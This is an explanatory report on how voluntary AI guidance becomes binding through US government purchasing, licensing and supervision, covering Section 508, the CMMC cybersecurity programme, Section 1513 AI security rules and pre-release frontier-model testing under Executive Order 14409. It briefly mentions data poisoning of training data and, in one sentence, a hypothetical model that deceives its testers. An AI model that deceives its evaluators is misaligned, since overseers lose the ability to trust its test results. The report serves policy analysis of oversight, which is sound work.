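# How Voluntary AI Guidance Becomes Binding Through Government Purchasing and Licensing

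## What makes guidance voluntary, and what can make it binding

Governments publish a great deal of advice on how companies should build and sell artificial intelligence (AI), including risk-management frameworks, codes of practice, technical standards and agreements on testing. Much of this advice has no legal force, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law or being fined. But governments also buy AI systems, license online services, approve data centres and decide how closely to monitor banks and software developers. When officials make one of those decisions depend on whether a company has followed the advice, the company has a reason to follow it even though no legislature has made it mandatory. Versions of this practice exist or are developing in the United States, China, the European Union, Singapore, South Korea, Japan and Australia.

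Voluntary guidance, in this broad sense, is any framework, code, standard or agreement that no law obliges a company to follow. American administrative lawyers use "guidance" more narrowly. *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo* (2018), which the Yale law professor gave to a House committee, defines it as an agency's general statements, short of binding regulations, about how it plans to use its discretion or read the law. US agencies must normally publish a proposal and take public comment before issuing a binding regulation. They can issue guidance without that step, so they produce enormous quantities of it. Parrillo's *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), which draws on interviews with 135 people in agencies, companies and advocacy groups, cites estimates that guidance runs to 20, 40 or even 200 times as many pages as regulations. Because guidance skips public comment,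 it must stay tentative. A firm that prefers another approach can propose it, and the agency should give the proposal a fair hearing.

AI frameworks often have less legal backing than the guidance in Parrillo's study, which filled in the details of statutes the agencies already enforced. A voluntary AI framework may have no statute under it, in which case any pressure to follow it has to come from somewhere else.

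### Three senses of "binding"

A rule is legally enforceable when a regulator or court can penalise anyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A commitment is contractually enforceable when a firm has promised it to a particular customer, who can then withhold payment, end the contract or sue. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, stresses in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that contract terms reach only the parties who signed. She also describes government contracts as lopsided, because the government can end the deal for its own convenience, while a supplier that disputes an instruction must typically keep working and seek money later.

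Firms obey some guidance that isn't legally binding because the consequences of refusing are too severe. Drug approval is the classic American example. No statute requires companies to design clinical studies the way Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance suggests. But a former senior FDA official told Parrillo that to win approval, a company should find out what the agency wants, then "do it and don't argue."

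Pressure to follow guidance is hard to challenge in court. US courts can strike down guidance that works as a regulation, but Parrillo found that judges mostly search the document for mandatory words such as "shall" and almost never act solely on evidence that an agency applies the guidance rigidly. Guidance carefully worded with "may" therefore usually survives.

The same testing standard can be optional for a company that sells only to consumers, a contractual duty for a rival with a defence contract, and necessary in practice for a start-up waiting on a permit. These companies differ in whether the government has a lever over them, which is something it can grant or withhold that gives a company reason to follow guidance. The main levers are contracts, permits and preferential treatment.

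### Purchasing, from specification to certification

Suppose an agency wants to buy an AI system for processing benefit claims and prefers a developer that has followed a published testing framework. Congress could write that preference into a statute, or the White House could impose it through the government-wide acquisition rules. The agency can also put it in its own tender without any new law. Tillipman (2026) sets out these routes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* and warns that Executive Order 14409's voluntary testing regime for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) could become binding in this way.

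The agency usually puts the requirement in the specification, where it describes what it wants to buy, such as a claims system that comes with test results in the framework's format. The agency can make the requirement a floor, which suppliers must meet to stay in the competition, or a discriminator, which is optional but improves a supplier's score. Tillipman thinks the discriminator is often more powerful at first, because suppliers adjust before anyone has announced a mandate, and an agency can later turn the discriminator into a floor.

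People disagree about which form works better, and anyone writing a safety requirement for AI has to choose between them. The same dispute arose over Section 508, the rule that US agencies must buy technology that people with disabilities can use. In *Making Federal Information Technology Accessible* (2004), Christopher Yukins, also a procurement scholar at George Washington, reports that many disability advocates wanted a pass-or-fail minimum, since an agency that merely scores accessibility can trade it away for a lower price. Yukins leaned towards scoring, because under a pass-or-fail test a vendor gains nothing by exceeding the minimum, and an agency may have to turn down a product that is better in every other respect.

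Before signing, the contracting officer must also judge whether the likely winner is "responsible", which roughly means able and trustworthy enough to do the work. Participation in a testing scheme can count toward that judgment too, if it is relevant to security or performance.

Once a contract clause incorporates the framework, the winning bidder has a contractual duty to comply, even if the framework is labeled voluntary. A flow-down clause extends that duty by requiring the supplier to impose the same term on its subcontractors. The US Department of Energy's 2026 clause on "unbiased" AI, for instance, flows down to subcontractors at every tier. Even without such a clause, a lead contractor that is responsible for its suppliers' failures has good reason to pass the terms along. A model developer that never signed a government contract can therefore be bound by obligations on audits, data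 handling or incident reporting (telling an authority promptly about serious harm or a near miss) through its agreement with a reseller.

The last step is certification, the supplier's formal statement that it meets the requirement. The agency then doesn't have to check everything itself, because the supplier bears the risk if that statement is wrong.

### What a false certification costs

In the United States, much of that risk comes from the False Claims Act, the government's main civil tool against fraud. The Act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. Covington explains in *An Underused Powerful Tool Can Fend Off False Claim Act Charges* (2026) that "knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. A supplier can therefore be liable even if it deliberately avoided learning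 that its claim was false, but not if it made an honest mistake.

Violators of the False Claims Act owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each false claim, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026). In a hypothetical case, a supplier falsely certifies that it tests every update to its model, sends 36 monthly invoices, and causes a loss of $2 million. It would owe $6 million in damages, plus about $0.5 million to $1.0 million in penalties if each invoice counts as a claim.

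Under the "implied certification" theory, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), a supplier that has not signed a separate false statement can still be liable if it requests payment while misrepresenting its compliance with a requirement that is material to the government's decision to pay. K&L Gates' *The Expanding False Claims Act* (2026) concludes that many kinds of contractual and regulatory requirements can now expose suppliers to liability.

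Materiality would probably decide a case built on AI guidance. The Court set a demanding standard, and an agency that knows about breaches and keeps paying weakens its own case. Officials have tried to settle the question in advance through contract wording. Executive Order 14398 of March 2026, on diversity programmes, makes contractors agree that its new clause is material to payment. After *Escobar*, such a declaration does not automatically settle the question, as Fox Rothschild's *FCA 101 Materiality* (2026) points out. The law is still unclear, and *Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026) describes a decision that still baffles litigants and courts a decade later.

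Enforcement is nonetheless active. The Justice Department reported $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments for fiscal year 2025, when whistleblowers filed nearly 1,300 suits, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The largest recoveries in the first half of 2026 concerned Medicare billing and customs duties, which have little to do with AI testing. In a more relevant case, two contractors agreed in June 2026 to pay more than $3.6 million over allegations that one of them had falsely certified itself as a veteran-owned business to win reserved contracts. In April, a technology company paid about $17.1 million over alleged breaches of the anti-discrimination terms in its federal contracts.

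Whistleblowers matter because they often see what an agency cannot. The Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. Defendants have argued that this is unconstitutional. On September 1, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected one of these arguments and sent others back to the trial court, according to Morgan Lewis's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026). Challenges are also pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

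How much all this affects AI guidance depends on how the certification is worded. A statement that a company ran a named test on a named date is either true or false, but a prosecutor would find very little to disprove in a statement that the company "manages risk appropriately."

### Licensing and the official's discretion

A licensing law forbids an activity until an official approves it, and the legal test is often broad. A new drug, for example, must be safe and effective. The agency has to decide what evidence is enough, and it sets out its preferences in guidance. An applicant may depart from them. A former FDA official told Parrillo that when a company asks to do so, the agency often tells it to go ahead, but that "it will be a review issue." The company then finds out whether its studies are acceptable only after it has paid for them.

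Parrillo finds that the strength of this pressure depends on four things: how much the approval is worth to the applicant, how unsure it is of getting approval without following the guidance, how much a second application would cost, and how freely the agency can delay. Delay may be the least visible of these and among the most effective. Carmakers need certification from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can ship a new model, and a former senior EPA official said a company cannot sue over a delay of one or two years, which is long enough for a competitor to get ahead. Paper mills also need EPA permits, but a mill that applies for renewal on time keeps its old permit until the new one arrives. The same former official said that mills push back much harder.

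Pesticide regulation offers an even clearer comparison, because the company and the agency stay the same and only the timing changes. A pesticide maker will do whatever studies the EPA wants before the agency registers its product, but it can decline such requests afterwards, because cancelling a registration would take the agency a lengthy proceeding.

Interviews cannot establish how often firms comply, and the government body that commissioned the study helped find Parrillo's interviewees. But industry lawyers, former officials and the watchdog group Public Citizen, who have little reason to agree, all gave much the same account of the FDA's leverage before approval.

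Guidance can become binding without officials intending it. When an agency grants one company an exception, the company's competitors ask why they can't have one too. Considering each exception takes staff time and often a senior official's signature. Refusing is easier, so the agency gradually comes to apply the guidance as rigidly as a rule.

### Preferential treatment

A government can also let every firm operate but give better treatment, such as lighter supervision, to those that follow its guidance. Bank examiners visit regularly, and the rules are complicated enough that examiners will nearly always find a problem. A bank that has earned their trust can expect less scrutiny and more benefit of the doubt. Losing that trust may lead to a lower supervisory rating, which can reduce the bank's chances of opening branches or completing a merger. One of Parrillo's interviewees described a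 bank that disagreed with demands from the consumer-protection regulator and whose main supervisor then refused to let it grow until it settled.

Faster review is a subtler incentive to follow guidance, since nobody has to announce it. An EPA official explained that applications whose studies follow the pesticide office's guidance get through faster because the office can evaluate them more easily.

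Presumed compliance, often called a safe harbour, goes furthest. The regulator presumes that a firm following a given code has met the underlying law, unless evidence shows otherwise. Other firms may still meet the law in their own way, but they have to prove it at their own expense, possibly to a sceptical official. The danger is the opposite of the one in licensing. If the code asks for too little, the people the law protects lose out, and Parrillo observes that they seldom take part in the individual proceedings where they might object.

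The benefit can turn into pressure without any change in the rules. When nine out of ten competitors accept lighter supervision, inspectors focus on the tenth. Guidance puts much less pressure on firms that don't need the regulator's approval and rarely deal with it. Parrillo found weak incentives to follow guidance in workplace safety, except at large firms, and in the Federal Trade Commission's consumer-protection work.

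### Section 508 and the spread to private buyers

The US accessibility rule shows how a purchasing requirement can reach buyers that it does not cover. Congress added Section 508 to the Rehabilitation Act in 1986 and strengthened it substantially in 1998 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Federal agencies must now develop, buy, maintain and use technology that is accessible to people with disabilities, unless doing so would impose an undue burden. Georgia Southern University's *Overview of Section 508* notes that the section does not apply to companies that make or sell technology, and that individuals cannot bring civil actions against the private sector under it. A software company may still sell an inaccessible product to any willing buyer, but it risks losing the largest customer in the market.

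In response, an industry group drew up the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template, a form on which a company describes how its product measures up to each federal standard. According to Tillipman, buyers outside government also began to demand this documentation, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into one product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. An early sign came in 2001, two months after the standards took effect, when the head of an accessibility consultancy told eWeek that the firm was getting nearly twice as many requests from companies as from government agencies, though this was only one firm's experience. The *Digital Accessibility Vendor Cookbook* from the Big Ten Academic Alliance, a group of American universities, still names the template as a common way for vendors to document accessibility.

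Section 508 is only part of the cause, though, because universities have legal duties of their own under the Americans with Disabilities Act and another section of the Rehabilitation Act. Most of them now ask for version 2.1 or 2.2 of the international web accessibility guidelines, a private standard, while Section 508 still refers to version 2.0. Yukins described a similar problem with the original federal web standards, which differed from the commercial ones. A popular checking program had to offer a separate test for each, and a website that passed the federal test could fail the commercial one.

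The spread of the form did not guarantee accessible products either. The template avoids plain yes-or-no answers, which, as Yukins notes, lets vendors describe their products with relatively little legal exposure. The General Services Administration, which oversees much federal buying, published its latest survey of 212 agencies and components, the *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, in March 2026. On average, agencies rated the conformance of their own technology at 1.96 on a five-point scale. They commonly include accessibility in their purchasing, but fewer than 30% almost always verify that what they receive conforms.

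### When a firm gives in

A rough rule captures the choice that a firm faces under any of these levers. It complies if

G + S + F > C + D

G is the profit from government sales that depend on compliance. S is the value of the credential with other buyers. F is the expected cost of refusing, apart from lost government sales: closer inspection, a slower permit, or official hostility. C is the direct cost of complying, including any legal risk from certifying, and D is the cost of the delay that compliance causes.

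Some invented figures show how the condition works. If G is $60 million, C is $20 million and everything else is zero, the firm complies. If complying also means holding back a product for testing, at a cost of $80 million in lost sales, the right-hand side rises to $100 million and the firm refuses unless S and F together exceed $40 million. If S, the credential's value with private buyers, is $20 million, and refusing carries a one-in-ten chance of a $250 million loss, so that F is $25 million, the left-hand side exceeds the right by $5 million and the firm complies. If the firm thinks the chance is only one in twenty, F drops to $12.5 million and it refuses.

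So the decision can depend heavily on a guess about how officials will react. In an ordinary licensing system, following guidance speeds up approval, so the cost of waiting falls on the firm that refuses and belongs in F. But when following the guidance means waiting, as it may with pre-release evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers get it), that cost belongs in D. The rule also assumes that a company decides as a single unit, which is rarely true. Parrillo found groups inside firms that favour following guidance even beyond what the law requires.

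### Four questions for any case

How binding guidance is depends on who controls the purchase or license, what a firm loses by refusing, what anyone actually checks, and whether a firm or a member of the public can challenge the decision. Some of these factors can make guidance more binding while others make it less so, as with Section 508. Each agency's purchasing staff apply standards that a separate federal board wrote. A vendor that refuses to meet them risks losing the federal sale but can still sell elsewhere, and there is little checking of compliance. A losing bidder can protest that the winner's product is inaccessible, but Yukins could find only one published decision on such a protest by the spring of 2004. People in the industry suggested that vendors feared their own products would not survive the same scrutiny. People with disabilities can complain or sue once an agency has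 installed inaccessible technology, but when Yukins wrote, it was unclear whether they could object before the purchase.

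## Contractor cybersecurity in the United States: from guidance to a condition of award

Under Section 508, agencies made accessibility a condition of purchase but rarely checked what they received. The Pentagon had the same problem with its suppliers' cybersecurity. It turned federal recommendations into a contract requirement, learned that suppliers were not consistently meeting it, and spent more than five years building a system of outside inspections. In July 2026 it suspended the main part of that system, four months before it was due to start. Congress has told the Pentagon to build AI security rules on the same base.

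### From a labelling order to a contract clause

By 2010, federal agencies had each invented their own labels for information that was sensitive but not classified. That November, President Obama signed Executive Order 13556, which created a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI), and called for one set of handling rules. Technical drawings of a weapon part are a typical example of CUI.

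The order bound agencies, but much of this information is stored on private companies' computers. The Pentagon alone relies on about 200,000 of these companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that cannot fine contractors, published Special Publication 800-171 for outside organisations that hold CUI. The version that defence contractors must follow has 110 requirements, including staff training, two-factor authentication and risk monitoring.

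The publication was not binding on companies until the Pentagon wrote it into contracts. Clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules has applied the 110 requirements since 2016, and contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement them. The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and it applies to subcontractors that handle the information. A government-wide clause sets 15 basic requirements for less sensitive material, known as federal contract information.

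Guidance written into a contract can get stuck at an old version, as the web standards in Section 508 did. NIST issued a third revision of 800-171 in 2024, but the Pentagon still enforces the second.

### What contractors certified and what auditors found

For years the Pentagon relied mostly on its suppliers' own reports that they met its cybersecurity requirements. In 2019 its inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently implement those requirements. A 2022 review by the same office found violations at all ten research contractors it examined, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Ten firms are too few to establish a violation rate for 200,000, but the industry's own assessments, cited in *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026), also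 found no company fully compliant. McLaughlin and Rishikof are not neutral on the remedy, since they have urged the government since 2022 to rely on verified security instead of self-reporting.

The case of MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, shows how a false certification can arise. Since late 2020 the Pentagon has required contractors covered by the 110 requirements to post a score for their own compliance, on a scale from −203 to 110. MORSECORP posted 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a whistleblower's False Claims Act suit.

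Two other settlements followed that year. Raytheon and a company that had bought part of its business agreed to pay $8.4 million over allegations that Raytheon had failed to secure an internal system used for defence work. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation paid $875,000 over allegations that included missing antivirus software at a laboratory and a score that did not describe any real system. These cases show that some contractors overstated their compliance, MORSECORP by a very wide margin. They can't show how common this is, because they include only the contractors that a whistleblower or investigator caught.

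Self-certification also changes the firm's incentives. In the earlier rule for when a firm gives in, G was the profit from government sales that depend on compliance. If nobody checks, those sales depend only on the firm's claim that it complies. A firm that has skipped the work can still collect G, so the main deterrent is F, the expected cost of getting caught.

### Three levels, and who does the checking

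Congress ordered the Pentagon, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, to develop a consistent framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Its main purpose was to verify that suppliers met the requirements already in their contracts, though it added some for the most sensitive work. Companies objected to the complexity and expense of the first version, and in November 2021 the Pentagon announced a simpler one with three levels.

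| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | Every three years, by the company itself or, for defence-related CUI, by an accredited outside organisation |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 against advanced attackers | Every three years, by a government assessment centre |

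In a self-assessment, the company reviews its own systems and reports the result. An outside assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews its employees and tests selected controls. The assessors are private firms authorised by the Cyber AB, a non-profit under contract with the Pentagon. Before authorisation, each firm must pass a Level 2 inspection by the government centre that handles Level 3. At every level, a company official must affirm compliance once a year, so a company that passes an inspection and then lets its defences lapse risks making a false certification.

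The programme office chooses the CMMC level according to the sensitivity of the data, and the contracting officer puts it in the tender. A bidder must have that level by the time of the award and can't make up for a missing certificate with a lower price.

The Pentagon put this into effect with two regulations. The first, in force since December 2024, set up the programme, and the second, in force since November 10, 2025, added the contract clause. The second also started a rollout in four phases:

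- Phase 1, from November 2025, introduced self-assessments as a condition of new contracts.
- Phase 2, planned for November 10, 2026, would have required many contractors with CUI to pass an outside assessment before award.
- Phase 3, planned for November 2027, would have added the Level 3 inspections.
- Phase 4, planned for November 2028, would have applied CMMC to all covered tenders, contracts and contract extensions.

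### The suspension of outside assessment

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* now allows officials to ask only for self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2. They must remove requirements for outside or government-led certification from open tenders, and from existing contracts at the next extension or routine modification. Companies must still meet the 110 requirements and report incidents, and the government can still inspect selected companies.

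The trade publication MeriTalk reported that a September 3 memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers. Six days later the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that more than 1,100 responses had come in and that over half favoured the pause. Davies also criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026) and for ignoring factory-floor machinery. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

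The Pentagon's main reason was the cost to small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of its suppliers. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that represents them, estimated that compliance costs a small firm $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. By these figures, dropping the outside assessment saves about $205,000, but nearly two-thirds of the cost remains. The Pentagon's own estimate for a small company's first outside assessment is lower, at about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessor. It excludes the cost of installing the controls, because the Pentagon reasoned that contractors should have installed them years ago.

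The suspension saves the most money for a firm that never did the work and no longer has to prove that it did. If complying would cost such a firm $388,600, and it expects to pay $4.6 million if caught, as MORSECORP did, the penalty alone would justify complying only if the firm put its chance of getting caught above about 8%. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* suggests that the pause may increase legal exposure, since the government now relies on companies' own statements. That is true for a company with a cautious lawyer, but the Pentagon has also given up a routine way of finding false statements.

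Companies with no CUI have also faced costs, because lead contractors have increasingly demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors whose work does not involve such information, in case it later does. CSIS describes this as a kind of insurance for the lead contractor. These flow-down demands reach further than the government intended, since the Pentagon had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1.

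### Were there enough assessors?

The other argument for the pause was that there might be too few assessors. At the end of 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if private assessors could not meet demand. Officials could have waived the requirement, but GAO thought frequent waivers would undermine the programme.

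McLaughlin and Rishikof dispute that there was a shortage. They count 1,666 Level 2 certifications between November 2025 and June 2026, more than three times the roughly 500 the Pentagon had projected for the first year. New certifications rose from 123 a month to 279, and they estimate that assessors working at half capacity could have completed more than 400.

Assessors had time to spare before the deadline, but that doesn't mean the system could have handled everyone. The Pentagon estimated that roughly 100,000 companies needed an assessment. At 400 a month, inspecting them all would take more than twenty years. Because certificates last three years, assessors would need to complete about 2,800 a month to keep up. The phased schedule would have spread out the demand, and more assessors would probably have entered the market, but the gap is large.

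The early certifications are nonetheless the best evidence that a purchasing condition changed what companies did. More than 1,600 companies passed an inspection before most of them had to, apparently because they expected to lose contracts otherwise. The number of certificates doesn't show whether those companies then suffered fewer data thefts.

### Suspending a rule by memo

Ninety-seven respondents commented on the proposed contract rule, according to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal. The suspension came by memo, without public comment. McLaughlin and Rishikof accept that the Pentagon may slow down a schedule in its own rule. But they argue that ordering officials to delete requirements from signed contracts goes further, because it changes a binding regulation without the public process the law requires. Their clearest objection is that the July memo forbade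 all waivers during the review, although the regulation lets senior officials grant them case by case.

The Pentagon could answer that it has only chosen what to ask for in its own purchases. An assessment firm that invested on the strength of the published date might have standing to sue, but even if it won, a court might limit the remedy to that firm. The Pentagon took nearly six years to get from the act of Congress to a contract clause, then suspended the part involving outside inspectors in one day. AI safety terms in contracts could be suspended just as quickly.

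### FedRAMP and Cyber Essentials

The government's scheme for cloud computing has a firmer legal basis, at least for now. In December 2011 a White House budget office memo created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. The memo required agencies to use FedRAMP when they bought cloud services, but providers with no interest in federal customers could ignore it. Providers that wanted federal business had their systems assessed against controls from another NIST publication. Unlike CMMC, FedRAMP relied on independent assessors from the beginning.

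Under FedRAMP, an agency can reuse a security review that another agency has accepted, so a provider does not have to start again with each customer. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 and told agencies to presume that an existing FedRAMP authorisation is adequate. Those provisions expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews them. FedRAMP also affects defence suppliers that do not sell cloud services, because a contractor that stores defence-related CUI with an outside cloud provider must choose one that meets security standards equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate level.

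Britain chose a much smaller set of requirements. Its Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control, protection against malware and prompt software updates. The government requires the certificate for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive information. At the basic tier, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside certification body reviews the answers. At the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the company's systems.

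The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer cyber-insurance claims. This figure is more useful to a buyer than a count of certificates because claims reflect actual harm. But it doesn't come from an experiment, and companies that seek certification are likely to be more careful about security already, so the certificate probably explains only part of the gap. Insurance claims also reveal little about espionage, the main threat CMMC was meant to counter, because victims may never notice it.

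### Section 1513: security rules for the Pentagon's AI

Congress applied the same method to AI in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then amend the defence purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow it. The framework must draw on NIST's publications wherever feasible, so the law is designed to turn voluntary guidance into a contract duty.

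The framework must address insider threats, staff training, tampering, theft, and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. It must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures. Its protections cover the finished product as well as source code, training data, algorithms, evaluation software, and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

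Requirements must be proportionate to the damage that theft or tampering would do. The Pentagon must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier should provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for intelligence and military command. The rules could also affect commercial models. A developer that uses the same weights for its Pentagon and public versions would have reason to protect them everywhere, because weights stolen from a commercial server are just as useful to a thief. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the rules to influence security standards in the general market (*CMMC for AI?*, 2026).

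The duty applies to any entity that has a contract "or other agreement" with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. It therefore covers deals that are not ordinary procurement contracts and are not automatically subject to the defence purchasing rules. The section excludes developers with no Pentagon business. It may also exclude a developer whose model reaches the military only through a reseller, because the definition depends on an agreement with the Pentagon and the section does not require contractors to pass the duty on to their suppliers. The Pentagon could close that gap in the clause it writes.

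The Pentagon also decides which systems count as highly capable, what the best practices are and how strictly they apply. It must weigh the benefits of security against the harm of slowing AI development, which a reluctant official could cite as a reason to require less. The section is about protecting AI from attackers and does not require testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Section 1533 of the same act does address testing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), it creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements.

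Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule. Its only fixed date was June 16, 2026, by which the Pentagon had to update the congressional defence committees on its progress. Congress did not require the Pentagon to publish that update or to finish anything by then. If moving from statute to contract clause took as long for the AI rules as it did for CMMC, the clause would take effect in late 2031.

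Congress asked the Pentagon to implement the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC. Seven months later, the Pentagon suspended outside assessment. Section 1513 does not specify who should inspect an AI contractor, so the Pentagon could let a developer certify the security of its own model weights, much as MORSECORP once certified its own score of 104.

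## Testing frontier models before release in the United States

Congress wrote Section 1513 to protect AI models from theft and sabotage. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has separately tested whether frontier models are themselves dangerous, under agreements that developers were free to decline. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that builds a larger scheme on those agreements and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Within four weeks, and without the government relying on a purchasing rule, one developer had taken two models offline because of a government letter and another had held back a broad launch at the government's request.

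### The testing agreements

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, promising it access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and kept the programme.

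On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two original agreements to fit the president's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) had already reported an agreement between Musk's xAI and the institute, while the institute was expecting cuts from Musk's cost-cutting drive in government. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among the five companies.

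CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on models that developers had handed over before release. The number doesn't show how often the tests found something dangerous, or whether any company changed a model as a result. Outsiders have had even less information since June, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The reports had not resumed by November.

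The office is also small and unsettled. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, and the head of NIST now fills in. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out CAISI's duties, so an administration that lost interest could probably let the testing lapse without asking Congress.

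CAISI has one formal link to federal buyers. In March 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA) to support evaluations for USAi, the platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI tools.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and the White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. Some people wanted to leave testing as it was. In the week of the May agreements, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, backed a proposal by the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier. Under the proposal, developers would agree to show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would give the government time to respond without requiring a new law. The institute warned that a compulsory checkpoint would become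 a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

The White House planned to sign an order in May with technology executives in the Oval Office, but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly called to object. The most prominent public complaint was that the draft would slow American developers in their race with China. Tillipman considers another concern more legally revealing, which is that a voluntary review could in effect become a licence.

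Trump signed a revised version twelve days later. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The revision cut the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the scheme's drafters must consult, so CAISI's parent department has at least some input.

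### How the order works

The Federal Register published the order under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark that measures a model's hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
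2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA director decides, in consultation with other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

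The 30-day period in the order ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although news reports often describe it as the last 30 days before release. The order does not limit how long the trusted-partner stage can last, so a developer that agrees to every step could wait much longer than 30 days to sell its model widely.

The benchmark is also narrow, covering only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that deceived its testers, would not be covered on those grounds. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards AI security.

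The order is ambiguous about the NSA's role. After describing the benchmark and the threshold, it assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. Tillipman reads it as judging each model. If it means both, one official would set the threshold and decide which models cross it.

A developer can choose whether to ask for a ruling and whether to grant access, but not whether its model is covered, because the order doesn't require the NSA director to wait for a request. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so a company that disagrees with its model's designation would need another legal basis to challenge it.

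The last sentence of Section 3 says that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president gave up nothing by including it, because he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute, and the order relies on none.

The order could bring covered developers new customers, although it sets no price and provides no contract. Section 2 directs CISA to help federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

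### Two models withdrawn and one held back

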